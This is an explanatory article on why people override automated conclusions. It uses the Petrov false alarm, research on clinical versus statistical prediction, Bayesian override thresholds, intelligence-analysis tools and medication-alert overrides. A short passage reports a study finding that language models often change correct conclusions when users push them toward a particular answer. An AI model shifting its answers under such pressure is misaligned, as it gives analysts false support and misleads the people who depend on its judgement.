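# Why people override a machine's conclusions: stated objections, missing context and gut feeling

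## The kinds of reason people give for overriding a machine

Automated systems offer conclusions about individual cases, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a sales forecast or a missile warning. Such a conclusion is an automated hypothesis, because it may be false. An override is a decision to act against that conclusion, made by a person with the authority to do so. Psychologists have compared human judgement with statistical prediction since the 1940s, and hospitals, courts, factories and armed forces now face the question of when a person should have the last word. The reason for an override affects what a designer can correct. If a doctor points to a wrong fact in a system's data, the designer can fix it, but a feeling that nobody can put into words leaves the designer with little to correct, even when the feeling is right.

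### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow from which the Soviet Union ran Oko, its new network of early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, a screen showed the word "launch", and within minutes the computers were reporting five American missiles in flight. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the command centre above him that the alarm was false. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure nothing had happened.

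Petrov was right to think the alarm was false, and *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) gives reflected sunlight as the likely cause. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background light. But high clouds sit above much of that air, and near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. To an infrared sensor, the glare would have looked like a rocket's hot exhaust.

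Sources disagree about whether the override changed history. The BBC article describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain had Petrov confirmed the attack. Podvig considers that extremely unlikely, because the alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain of command automatically, several higher centres would have assessed it, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, also plays down the decision in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), arguing that the leadership would have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Podvig's view has better support, since the popular version assumes that Soviet policy was to launch on warning, which it was not.

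Petrov had the authority that an override requires, although writers sometimes describe him as having disobeyed orders. He explained in the BBC interview that the decision rested with the duty officer, and Forden and colleagues describe validating the satellites' warnings as his centre's job. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the European Union's own institutions, includes this authority in its definition of a human operator in TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under a July 2026 amendment, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from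 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

### Sorting Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known argument was that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," as he told the Washington Post in 1999 (quoted in Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). This is a specific disagreement, meaning a reason that names a fact, a premise or a counterexample that others can check. The fact was the count on the screen, and the premise was that an American first strike would be massive. Petrov had heard this repeatedly, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A colleague could have disputed the premise. Soviet leaders of the time feared a decapitating strike, according to a study of the incident by the London policy institute Chatham House, and a strike on the leadership alone might have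 needed few missiles.

He also distrusted the alert because it was so strong. He told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in the circumstances. An engineer with access to the software could have tested that doubt. A designer can also change the next version of a system to account for a specific disagreement. Chatham House observes that programmers could have written a rule about the number of incoming missiles into the algorithm, but that they would struggle to foresee every such rule. From the following year, the Soviet designers apparently instead dedicated a satellite in a different orbit to watching the same missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once.

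Other reasons came from outside the satellite system. Radar operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, while the computer worked from satellite data alone. He also knew that Oko was new, having entered formal service only in December 1982. Podvig lists its doubtful reliability and known false alarms among the factors that shaped Petrov's assessment. Chatham House reports that Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. This kind of reason is called missing context, meaning information about the case that the person has but the system has no input for. It often overlaps with specific disagreement, because other people can usually check it too.

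The standard illustration of missing context is the broken leg, which the American psychologist Paul Meehl introduced in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula, fitted to a professor's past habits, gives a 90 per cent probability that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who then learns that the professor has just broken a leg should drop the forecast, even though the formula is good. Broken legs are so rare that nobody fitting the formula would have had a reason, or enough data, to include them.

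When Meehl was writing, many psychologists doubted that anything could be inferred about a single person from figures about groups. Gordon Allport had argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The broken leg example shows that a single case can contain a decisive fact that the group figures leave out, but it supports little more of the complaint than that. In a later article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl stressed how unusual the example is. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and it keeps nearly everyone at home whatever their personality. The exceptions that clinicians believe they see in their patients are rarely as easy to verify or as uniform in their effects.

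The evidence supports Meehl. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies comparing clinicians with statistical methods found the clinicians more accurate. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout state the general principle that statistical rules predict at least as well as experts when both have the same evidence. Extra evidence is therefore the most promising ground for an override. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians allowed to depart from a formula made too many exceptions and overturned more correct conclusions than incorrect ones.

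Tacit knowledge is skill or knowledge that people gain through experience and cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say which features they go by. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed and angle of lean, but hardly any of them could state the rule. People with tacit knowledge may still be able to demonstrate it, and an observer can test it by checking the results.

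"I had a funny feeling in my gut," Petrov said in the same 1999 interview in which he gave the argument about five missiles. A gut feeling is a sense that something is wrong in a particular case, without a reason the person can state. It is a single reaction, whereas tacit knowledge is a lasting ability to judge such cases. A feeling that comes from long experience carries information, but fear, fatigue or a bad mood can produce one that feels much the same. Petrov had both a feeling and arguments, but according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he insisted to the end of his life that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic.

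Vague confidence is a general belief that one's own judgement is better than the machine's, not based on any feature of the case. It is a weaker reason than a gut feeling. Petrov came close to this when he told the BBC that his superiors were lucky to have had him on shift, because he was the only one in his team with a civilian education and his colleagues had learned only to give and obey orders. His education may well explain why he questioned the alarm, but it gave him no reason to think the alarm was false, because he would have had the same education if the missiles had been real.

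People also override a machine whose conclusion they accept, because their goal differs from the one the system predicts or optimises. This is a difference of aim. A driver may believe the estimated travel time but turn down the fastest route because the coast road is prettier. A more accurate system would not change the driver's mind, so the designer would have to offer a different goal or leave the choice to the driver. One version of Petrov's story also fits this description. WGBH quotes him as having told himself, "I won't be the cause of World War III." An officer with that motive might dismiss an alarm that he thought was probably true. But in the interview that the Los Angeles Times carried in 2015, Petrov denied having had time for such thoughts: "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was."

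Researchers who study overrides in large sets of records can seldom tell these kinds of reason apart. They call everything the person sees and the algorithm does not "private information", whether or not it is useful. This can include a broken leg, what a trained eye notices, and an irrelevant impression of someone's manner.

### When intuition deserves trust

When a feeling comes without a reason, others can only judge it by where it came from. Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had long studied skilled people at work, set out to find where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for observable cues to be reliably connected with what is going on or what will happen next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those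 cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions, and firefighting largely does too. Klein's interviews include a fire officer who ordered a crew out of a burning house on a sudden sense of danger, moments before the floor gave way. The fire was in the basement. Talking it over afterwards, the officer could explain that the living room had been too hot for the small fire they could see, and too quiet. The feeling had rested on cues that another firefighter could learn. According to Kahneman and Klein, picking shares and forecasting politics years ahead fail the first condition because the available cues are too weak, and decades of practice do not help.

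Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients. The hunches kept coming true because the physician was spreading the disease. To the physician, this must have felt like growing expertise, which is why Kahneman and Klein warn against treating confidence in an intuition as evidence that it is sound.

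How well Petrov's feeling meets the conditions depends on what it was about, and his interviews don't make that clear. If he felt that the United States would not attack in this way, the feeling fails the second condition, because nobody had ever watched a real nuclear attack begin and so nobody could have learned how one looks on a screen. A feeling that the computer was misbehaving has a better claim to meeting it, since he had worked on that computer's faults for weeks and debugging gives fast and fairly clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein point out that experts often have real skill in some parts of their job and none in others, and do not notice when they cross from one to the other.

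### Stated reasons and causes

The reason a person gives for a decision may not be what caused it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, researchers asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

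Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. When asked why they did something, people offer a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would. The theory is often correct, because the plausible cause is often the actual one. When it is wrong, the speaker is sincere and has no way of noticing. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later narrowed the claim in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they do a task, but become less reliable when they explain it afterwards.

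The interviews in which Petrov gave his reasons date from 16 to 32 years after the event, which the Soviet authorities kept secret until the 1990s. Chatham House had to rely mainly on such interviews, and its analysts suspect that he may have settled on an interpretation before he was aware of choosing one. The accounts also conflict on simpler points. Podvig writes that the visual check failed to confirm a launch, whereas Chatham House says poor weather prevented any visual check. The BBC article first says that Petrov decided not to report the alarm to his superiors, but later describes him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. A record from the night itself would help, but the logbook may be unreliable, because Petrov was reprimanded a few days later for mistakes in it.

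The argument about five missiles could still be sound, even if it played no part in the decision, and a designer can act on it either way. But researchers cannot establish from an interview that a stated reason affected the decision. To test that, they would have to run officers through simulated alarms, some with five missiles and some with five hundred, and see whether their judgement changes.

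### How good a reason has to be

Most machines that people supervise are right most of the time, and that sets a standard for overriding them. Take a yes-or-no question on which the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. Before the reviewer has noticed anything, the odds that it is wrong in the case at hand are 1 to 9. The reviewer then has some reason for doubt. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a sign appears when a condition holds than when it does not. Here the sign is the reviewer's reason and the condition is that the machine is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the new odds:

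odds of error after the reason = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

Overriding a machine makes a correct answer more likely only if, given the person's reason, the machine is more likely to be wrong than right. If the odds that it is wrong start at 1 to 9, the reason must be more than nine times as likely to arise when the machine is wrong as when it is right. In general, with an error rate of *p*, this likelihood ratio must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*.

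Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 conclusions right and 100 wrong, and a reviewer has a bad feeling about 60 of the errors and 90 of the correct conclusions. The feeling occurs in 60 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of correct conclusions, so it is informative, with a likelihood ratio of 6. Yet if the reviewer overrides the machine every time the feeling occurs, they fix 60 errors and create 90 new ones, and accuracy drops from 90 to 87 per cent. If the reviewer had the feeling about only 45 of the correct conclusions, the ratio would be 12 and accuracy would rise to 91.5 per cent. On questions with more than two possible answers, the ratio needed to improve accuracy is even higher, because the reviewer can be right that the machine is wrong and still choose another wrong answer.

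The same calculation shows that vague confidence never justifies overriding a machine that is usually right, because a belief held in every case is as common when the machine is right as when it is wrong, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Disagreement is slightly better evidence. A reviewer who answers the question independently and is right 80 per cent of the time will disagree with 80 per cent of the machine's errors and 20 per cent of its correct conclusions, a ratio of 4. To reach 9 by disagreement alone, the reviewer would have to be right 90 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the machine. If the reviewer and the machine tend to get the same hard cases wrong, even 90 per cent is not enough.

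Petrov's reasons differ greatly in strength on this scale. The silence of the ground radar was weaker evidence than it sounds, because those radars could detect a missile only once it rose above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so for roughly the first 15 minutes the radar would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. Petrov decided after about five minutes, according to WGBH, so the silence had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The count of five missiles was much stronger evidence, provided he was right that a real strike would be massive. Several reasons can together clear a threshold that none clears alone, because their ratios multiply, but only if they are independent, so two doubts that come from the same distrust of the software should not count twice.

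The starting odds that the machine is wrong matter as much as the reason for overriding it, and they have to be the odds for that kind of output. A detector that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases overall may be wrong nearly every time it reports something extremely rare. Every earlier Soviet warning of a nuclear attack had been false, so Petrov's starting odds that the machine was wrong were much higher than 1 to 9, and he needed a ratio much lower than 9.

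The two possible mistakes usually differ in how much harm they do, though so far they have counted equally. When they differ, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the harm from overriding a correct conclusion, divided by the harm from leaving a wrong one in place.

| Machine's error rate | Ratio needed, equal costs | Ratio needed if leaving an error in place costs three times as much | Ratio needed if overriding a correct conclusion costs three times as much |
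|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 33 | 297 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.8 | 7 |

Suppose a screening program is wrong in 10 per cent of both its "healthy" and its "ill" results, and missing an illness is three times as bad as treating a healthy person. A doctor then needs a reason with a ratio above 3 to overrule "healthy", and one above 27 to overrule "ill". A hunch that justifies another test may therefore be far too weak to justify sending the patient home. If the threshold is below 1, as in one cell of the table, the person should overrule the machine even without a special reason, which means that someone has set the machine's cut-off in the wrong place.

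In the 2015 Associated Press interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, Petrov said that he had been "only 50/50" when he decided. At even odds, neither answer is more likely to be right, so the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. If he had dismissed a real attack, the leadership would have lost minutes of preparation, which mattered less because Soviet forces were designed to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. If he had confirmed a false one, the General Staff could, by Podvig's account, have done no more than issue a preliminary command, which made the missiles ready to receive a launch order without giving one. Both mistakes were less serious than in the legend. Confirming a false attack still looks worse, because it could have brought the Soviet arsenal a step closer to use when nobody had fired anything.

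## Intelligence analysts who object to a computed hypothesis

Intelligence analysts usually have longer than the minutes Petrov had to judge a single alarm, but they must choose between several explanations of the same incomplete and conflicting reports. Their standard aid, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, is a table in which they mark how the evidence bears on each explanation, so they need explanations before they can use it. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes CISpaces, short for Collaborative Intelligence Spaces, a research prototype for the earlier step of turning scattered reports into explanations. The researchers designed it with professional analysts. An analyst draws a map of the evidence, and the program computes which explanations are coherent. Analysts who disagree with the result can add a specific objection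 to the map as another claim. The program then computes again, and they can see exactly how the objection affects the result.

### From claims to hypotheses

The analyst starts by moving pieces of information onto a canvas and adding their own claims. A green "Pro-link" runs from one or more premises to a conclusion they support. A red "Con-link" runs from a statement to another it conflicts with. Each Pro-link works as a rule that can fail. The premises give a reason to accept the conclusion, but later information can cancel it. An argument is a chain of these rules from starting statements to a conclusion.

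Many links follow patterns that recur in ordinary reasoning, which philosophers call argumentation schemes. In the argument from expert opinion, for example, a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. Each scheme has critical questions about how it tends to go wrong. For expert opinion, they include whether the source is credible, whether its expertise is in the right field and whether other experts agree. For a claim about causes, they include whether the cause happened, whether it came before the effect and whether something else could have produced the same effect. An analyst who dislikes a conclusion can use these questions as a checklist to look for mistakes.

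The program finds the hypotheses using a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It searches for sets of arguments in which no argument attacks another. If an argument outside the set attacks one inside it, an argument in the set must attack it back. The set must also be large enough that no more arguments can be added without breaking one of these two rules. Toniolo and colleagues treat each such set as one hypothesis. The same map can produce several hypotheses, and under each one the program marks every claim as supported, unsupported or undecided. It does not estimate how probable the hypotheses are.

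### The illness in Kish

Two American analysts helped write the scenario that Toniolo and colleagues use to demonstrate the program. In the fictional city of Kish, livestock and residents are falling ill, and the local pumping station has exploded. People near the explosion are violently sick. A laboratory run by a non-governmental organisation has reported toxic bacteria in the water supply. Some bacteria can react with the chlorine in a water system and release explosive gas, so the bacteria might explain both the explosion and the illness. Alternatively, somebody may have planted a bomb that released the substances making people ill.

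The program finds three hypotheses in the map. It rejects a fourth combination, in which gas caused the explosion and a bomb caused the illness, as self-contradictory. The table shows the three hypotheses and what happens to each when an analyst raises one of two objections.

| Cause of the explosion | Cause of the illness near it | If nobody can show that the laboratory is an expert source | If the report about emergency water is out of date |
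|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Contaminated water | Removed | Survives, but the illness has no explanation |
| Bomb | Contaminated water | Removed | Removed |
| Bomb | Substances from the bomb | Survives | Survives |

For the first objection, the analyst selects the critical question of whether the laboratory is an expert source. The program then adds the claim that it is not to the map, with a Con-link to the argument from expert opinion. Until somebody supplies a reason to regard the laboratory as an expert, the claim that there are bacteria in the water counts as unsupported. Without bacteria there is no gas and no contaminated water, so both hypotheses that depend on them disappear. If a colleague then adds that the laboratory is accredited for water testing, and links this against the objection, both hypotheses return.

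An analyst who questions a laboratory's credentials does not have to show that the laboratory made a mistake. This rule forces people to defend assumptions they might otherwise miss, but it also lets the program remove a hypothesis without evidence that it is false. In Kish, such a question leaves a bomb as the only explanation on the screen, although nobody has learned anything new about a bomb. An analyst in a hurry could easily take this as confirmation of a bomb.

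The second objection relies on the program's record of where each piece of information came from. The water hypotheses assume, based on a crisis report, that emergency crews near the explosion are using the local supply. An analyst who looks up the report's history finds that it is about a year too old to describe the present crisis, so contaminated water no longer explains the illness near the explosion. The laboratory's finding is unaffected, so gas remains a possible cause of the explosion, and the analyst knows that the illness needs further investigation.

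Both objections attack a premise, which argumentation theorists call undermining. Rebutting means arguing for a conclusion that contradicts another. The arguments for gas and for a bomb rebut each other, so the program keeps both, in separate hypotheses. Nothing in the map attacks the objection to the laboratory, so the bacteria drop out of every hypothesis. An analyst who argues for a different conclusion will therefore usually add a hypothesis to the list, while one who finds a premise that nobody can defend will shorten it. However, the program treats some questions about premises as two-way conflicts, so that analysts can compare the hypotheses with and without the premise.

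Petrov's argument about five missiles was a rebuttal, since it argued directly that there was no attack. Someone who knew that sunlit clouds could look like rocket exhaust could have undermined the alarm instead. An undermining objection is more useful to a designer because it identifies the faulty input. A rebuttal may be just as sound, but the designer still has to find where the machine's reasoning failed.

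Analysts can type any statement into the map, including context that most other systems would lack. If they lack a fact themselves, CISpaces lets them question the public. In the Kish example, ten residents report the temperature and colour of their tap water. The average temperature is 21.1°C, and the analyst has decided in advance to count 20°C or more as evidence of contamination. But six of the ten describe the water as clear, which is evidence against contamination. The program turns each result into an argument, finds that the two conflict, and leaves the hypotheses unchanged. It gives a temperature barely above the threshold as much weight as the colour of the water.

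### What six analysts thought of it

Six expert analysts from the UK and the US evaluated CISpaces after watching a ten-minute video that demonstrated it on a similar scenario. They did not use it themselves. They answered 35 multiple-choice questions, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and 17 open questions. They rated their experience with similar tools, how far CISpaces would improve their analyses, how relevant and easy to use it seemed, and whether they would adopt it. Most of the median answers were favourable. In their comments, analysts liked that they could compare hypotheses on the screen and follow a colleague's reasoning.

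Their main complaint was about time. One analyst expected writing out every claim and building the diagrams to increase the time required "tenfold", and added that time is the one thing analysts lack. Another thought the program might be more useful for training. The objection is serious because a separate focus group of five analysts had earlier named saving time as by far the most important requirement for a new tool. Several of the six thought CISpaces would suit long-term strategic work, or complicated problems that many analysts work on together, where the time spent building a map matters less.

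The evaluation measured opinions, not accuracy. Nobody solved a case with CISpaces, so the results cannot show whether the critical questions lead analysts to correct objections or whether the work takes ten times as long. In their abstract, Toniolo and colleagues write that their methods "advance performance in intelligence analysis", which goes well beyond this evidence. Their conclusion, that the methods may do so, is fairer. With so few participants, the statistical model of the answers also produced an odd result, in which analysts who expected better output from the program tended to rate it as slightly less useful after adjustment for other factors. The evidence is somewhat better for SWARM, a platform on which groups write and discuss intelligence reports. Toniolo and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation in which the quality of the reports improved, though a better report can still reach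 the wrong conclusion.

Accuracy is hard to measure in this field. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British government's defence research laboratory, points out that people who act on an intelligence assessment rarely learn what would have happened if they had acted differently. The armed forces also have few people to spare for controlled experiments, so studies are often too small to give statistically significant results.

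### A doubt with no claim to attack

Suppose nobody can vouch for the laboratory in Kish, and the bomb is the only explanation left. An analyst who has followed the city for years feels that this is wrong but cannot say which claim is false. The critical questions may help. The map identifies a suspect, "Jane Doe", partly because she dropped a package near the pumping station, and one standard question is whether anyone else fits the same description. On reading it, the analyst might realise that couriers leave packages there every day, and that this had caused the unease. The feeling would then have become a specific disagreement, as it did for the fire officer in Klein's interviews.

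If none of the questions brings out a reason, the analyst can leave the doubt out of the map, and the program will continue to mark the bomb as supported. Or they can type "this explanation is wrong" and draw a Con-link from it to the bomb. A claim needs no support to enter the map, and the version of CISpaces that the analysts evaluated does not weigh arguments against each other, so every attack succeeds unless another argument counters it. The feeling alone would therefore remove the hypothesis as effectively as a forensic report. Neither option is good, because an informative feeling should raise the odds that the machine is wrong without settling the question.

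This limitation also affects clearly stated objections. *GroundWork* (2026), a study of experts who worked with a language model and a structured map of arguments, found that labelling evidence as support or attack captures only part of how experts judge it. It recommends that systems record separately what role a piece of evidence plays in an argument, where it came from and how much weight it deserves. An analyst could then mark a report as doubtful without rejecting it.

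Research on how analysts work suggests that an unexplained doubt can also be a prompt to investigate. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), studied six experienced analysts in British defence intelligence, asking each to describe a memorable task from start to finish. The analysts relied on intuition mostly near the beginning of a task, to fill gaps in their first picture of the situation, pick out what mattered and choose which lines of inquiry to follow. One compared the job to that of a family doctor, who looks at something and either sees nothing wrong or notices that it is different and investigates.

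The analysts applied a stricter standard once they had a hypothesis. Colleagues challenged it, sometimes with one playing devil's advocate, and an analyst who could not justify a statement was expected to recheck the work. Analysts also recorded their assumptions and sources so that they could explain their conclusions if asked years later. In these accounts, an unexplained feeling can start an inquiry, but the conclusion needs reasons that others can examine. A system could support the same practice by letting analysts flag a hypothesis as doubtful without explaining why. The flag would prompt a search for more evidence and leave the hypothesis in place.

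The interviews show how analysts believe they use intuition, but not how often it is right. Each lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and a single researcher sorted the statements into themes, although the analysts checked the diagrams of their own accounts. Like Petrov, the analysts may have described a more orderly process than the one they went through.

How much to trust an analyst's intuition also depends on the problem. Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that analysts can check, from mysteries, which often depend on human behaviour and may have no definite answer. Where an enemy will attack next is a puzzle, and what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years is a mystery. By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, an analyst could develop skill at recurring puzzles, because events soon show who was right, but not at long-range political forecasts. The National Research Council's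 *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) notes that American intelligence agencies have long known about the drawbacks of relying on expert intuition and the biases typical of analysts. Robinson (2024), drawing on Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, in effect argues that analysts cannot rigidly separate facts from intuition. Both can be true, since analysts may be unable to work without intuition and still need to check its conclusions.

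According to Dstl, AI that supports structured methods is currently easier to build than AI that supports intuition, although the laboratory is attempting both. Some analysts told its researchers that working with certain AI systems felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

### Ranked hypotheses for naval operators

Military systems that rank hypotheses can represent degrees of doubt, but some accept fewer kinds of objection than CISpaces does. *Hypothesis Management in Support of Inferential Reasoning* (Haberlin, da Costa and Laskey, 2010) describes one of these, PROGNOS, a proof of concept that George Mason University was developing for the US Office of Naval Research to help naval decision-makers anticipate threats at sea. A hypothesis in PROGNOS is a planned action described in seven fields: the organisation behind it, the target, the vessel, the method of delivery, the location,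 the time and the operational setting. In the worked example, a fictional terrorist group plans to smuggle radioactive material into the United States on a merchant ship, transferring it to small boats off the north-east coast within six weeks.

Each field except the setting has a credibility weight, which depends on the source of the information. A report from a friendly unit will usually count for more than one from an informant. To search the stored hypotheses, an operator fills in as many fields as they like and gives each a priority. An operator who is certain which group is involved, almost certain of the target and fairly confident about the timing might enter priorities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.75. The program then retrieves and ranks the matching hypotheses.

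An operator who begins to doubt the timing can lower its priority from 0.75 to 0.4 without giving a reason, and the ranking will reflect the doubt without discarding the hypothesis. CISpaces has no equivalent. But the doubt has to concern one of the seven fields, so an operator who finds the whole story too neat has no number to change. There is also no field for a fact like Meehl's broken leg, such as the news that the suspect ship has lost its engine. A free-text claim in CISpaces could express that fact. A system that handled both unexplained doubts and unexpected facts would need open-ended claims as well as weights, and would have to prevent people from increasing the weight on whatever they already believed.

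### Challenging a language model's hypothesis

Language models can draft claims and links from raw reports, which may remove much of the labour that the analysts complained about. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) combines computational argumentation with language models so that people can contest the resulting decisions. Models can also propose the hypotheses. *Before the Action* (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases, and in one mode let them choose from 12 techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The benchmark scores the models' hypotheses and does not measure how well analysts challenge them.

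A system that does all the reading and structuring for analysts could make them worse at objecting, because an analyst who has not read the documents may sense that a hypothesis is wrong but be unable to name the false claim. *GroundWork* found that building the structure of an argument can help experts make sense of the evidence, and suggests that a system should sometimes offer only part of the structure and leave the analyst to complete it. In the evaluation of *VisPile* (2025), a tool that combines language models with diagrams of connections between people, places and events, six professional US intelligence analysts each spent an hour exploring documents. Many used the tool to look for alternative hypotheses, but they mainly tried the features that saved them from reading. All six were concerned about whether they could trust and understand the output, and the study concluded that analysts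 must be able to trace it to its sources.

Hepenstal and colleagues argue that analysts cannot properly apply their expertise to a system's result without its reasoning, because they cannot see which lines of inquiry the system followed or missed. They can still reject the result, but only by arguing for a different conclusion or saying that it feels wrong.

Unlike CISpaces, a language model will accept "this feels wrong" as an objection, but it may then change its answer for no good reason. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift when someone pushed them towards a particular answer. A model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that an analyst's objection is sound. One check is to start again and push the model in the opposite direction.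 If it changes its answer just as readily, its agreement is no evidence for the objection.

There is little evidence on whether analysts' challenges to language models are correct. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators who work from public sources, found that researchers have studied decision support less directly than report generation. It cites Mukhopadhyay and Luther, who argue that people must check AI-generated intelligence before it reaches decision-makers. Researchers could test analysts' challenges by giving them closed cases with known answers and planting errors in some of the model's hypotheses. They would need to count both the errors the analysts caught and the correct hypotheses they rejected, and compare objections that named a false claim with those based on a feeling.

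## Prescribers who dismiss medication alerts

Researchers can often check whether a doctor was right to dismiss a computer's warning about a drug, which they can rarely do when an intelligence analyst rejects a hypothesis. The hospital records the warning, the order and often the doctor's reason, and a reviewer can later judge the decision from the patient's chart. Hospitals have collected millions of these reasons, but many are uninformative because busy doctors picked them from a menu to get past the warning.

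### How an alert fires

When a prescriber orders a drug in a patient's electronic health record, software compares the order with other information in the record, such as the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. If it finds a match with one of its rules, it displays an alert that the order could harm the patient. Many rules concern drug interactions. For instance, some antibiotics strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, so a patient who takes both is more likely to bleed.

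Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe a typical system used by primary care practices in Boston, with about 5,000 interaction rules and three levels of alert. If a combination was life-threatening, the prescriber had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert. Less serious interactions produced a message that did not interrupt the prescriber's work. To override a middle-level alert, the prescriber had to choose a reason from a short menu. They could promise to monitor the patient or change the dose, say that the patient had taken both drugs before without trouble, say that no other drug would do, or choose "Other", which had a text box.

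Override rates depend on what an alert covers and how easily people can dismiss it. In 2023, prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 allergy alerts, according to Masud, Cimino and Colicchio's *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 per cent, and reminders about 1 per cent.

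Prescribers overrode one alert based on patients' genes less often than they override most alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines this alert, which flags patients who break down common anti-inflammatory painkillers slowly. Between 2020 and 2024, prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37 per cent. The rate was 60 per cent for patients who had taken these painkillers before and, by subtraction, about 4 per cent for the rest. Prescribers were apparently responding to differences between patients, though having taken a drug before does not prove that it was safe.

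### Two million reasons from ten organisations

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the interaction alerts that ten American healthcare organisations showed in 2016. Prescribers overrode 2.8 million of 3.1 million alerts, or 91 per cent, and chose a reason from a menu for about 2 million of them. The menus had between 3 and 100 options and together contained 177 different reasons, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories. The table gives each category's share of the recorded reasons, calculated from their counts, and the kind of reason it most resembles.

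| Category | Share of recorded reasons | Closest kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | Accepts the warning |
| Not clinically significant | 20.5% | Specific disagreement |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18.2% | Difference of aim |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 5.9% | Missing context |
| Dose adjusted | 5.1% | Accepts the warning |
| Not related to drug interactions | 4.2% | None |
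| Not the recipient's responsibility | 2.6% | None |
| Not ordering a medication | 2.6% | Missing context |
| Agrees with the alert | 0.6% | Accepts the warning |
| See comments | 0.4% | Unknown |
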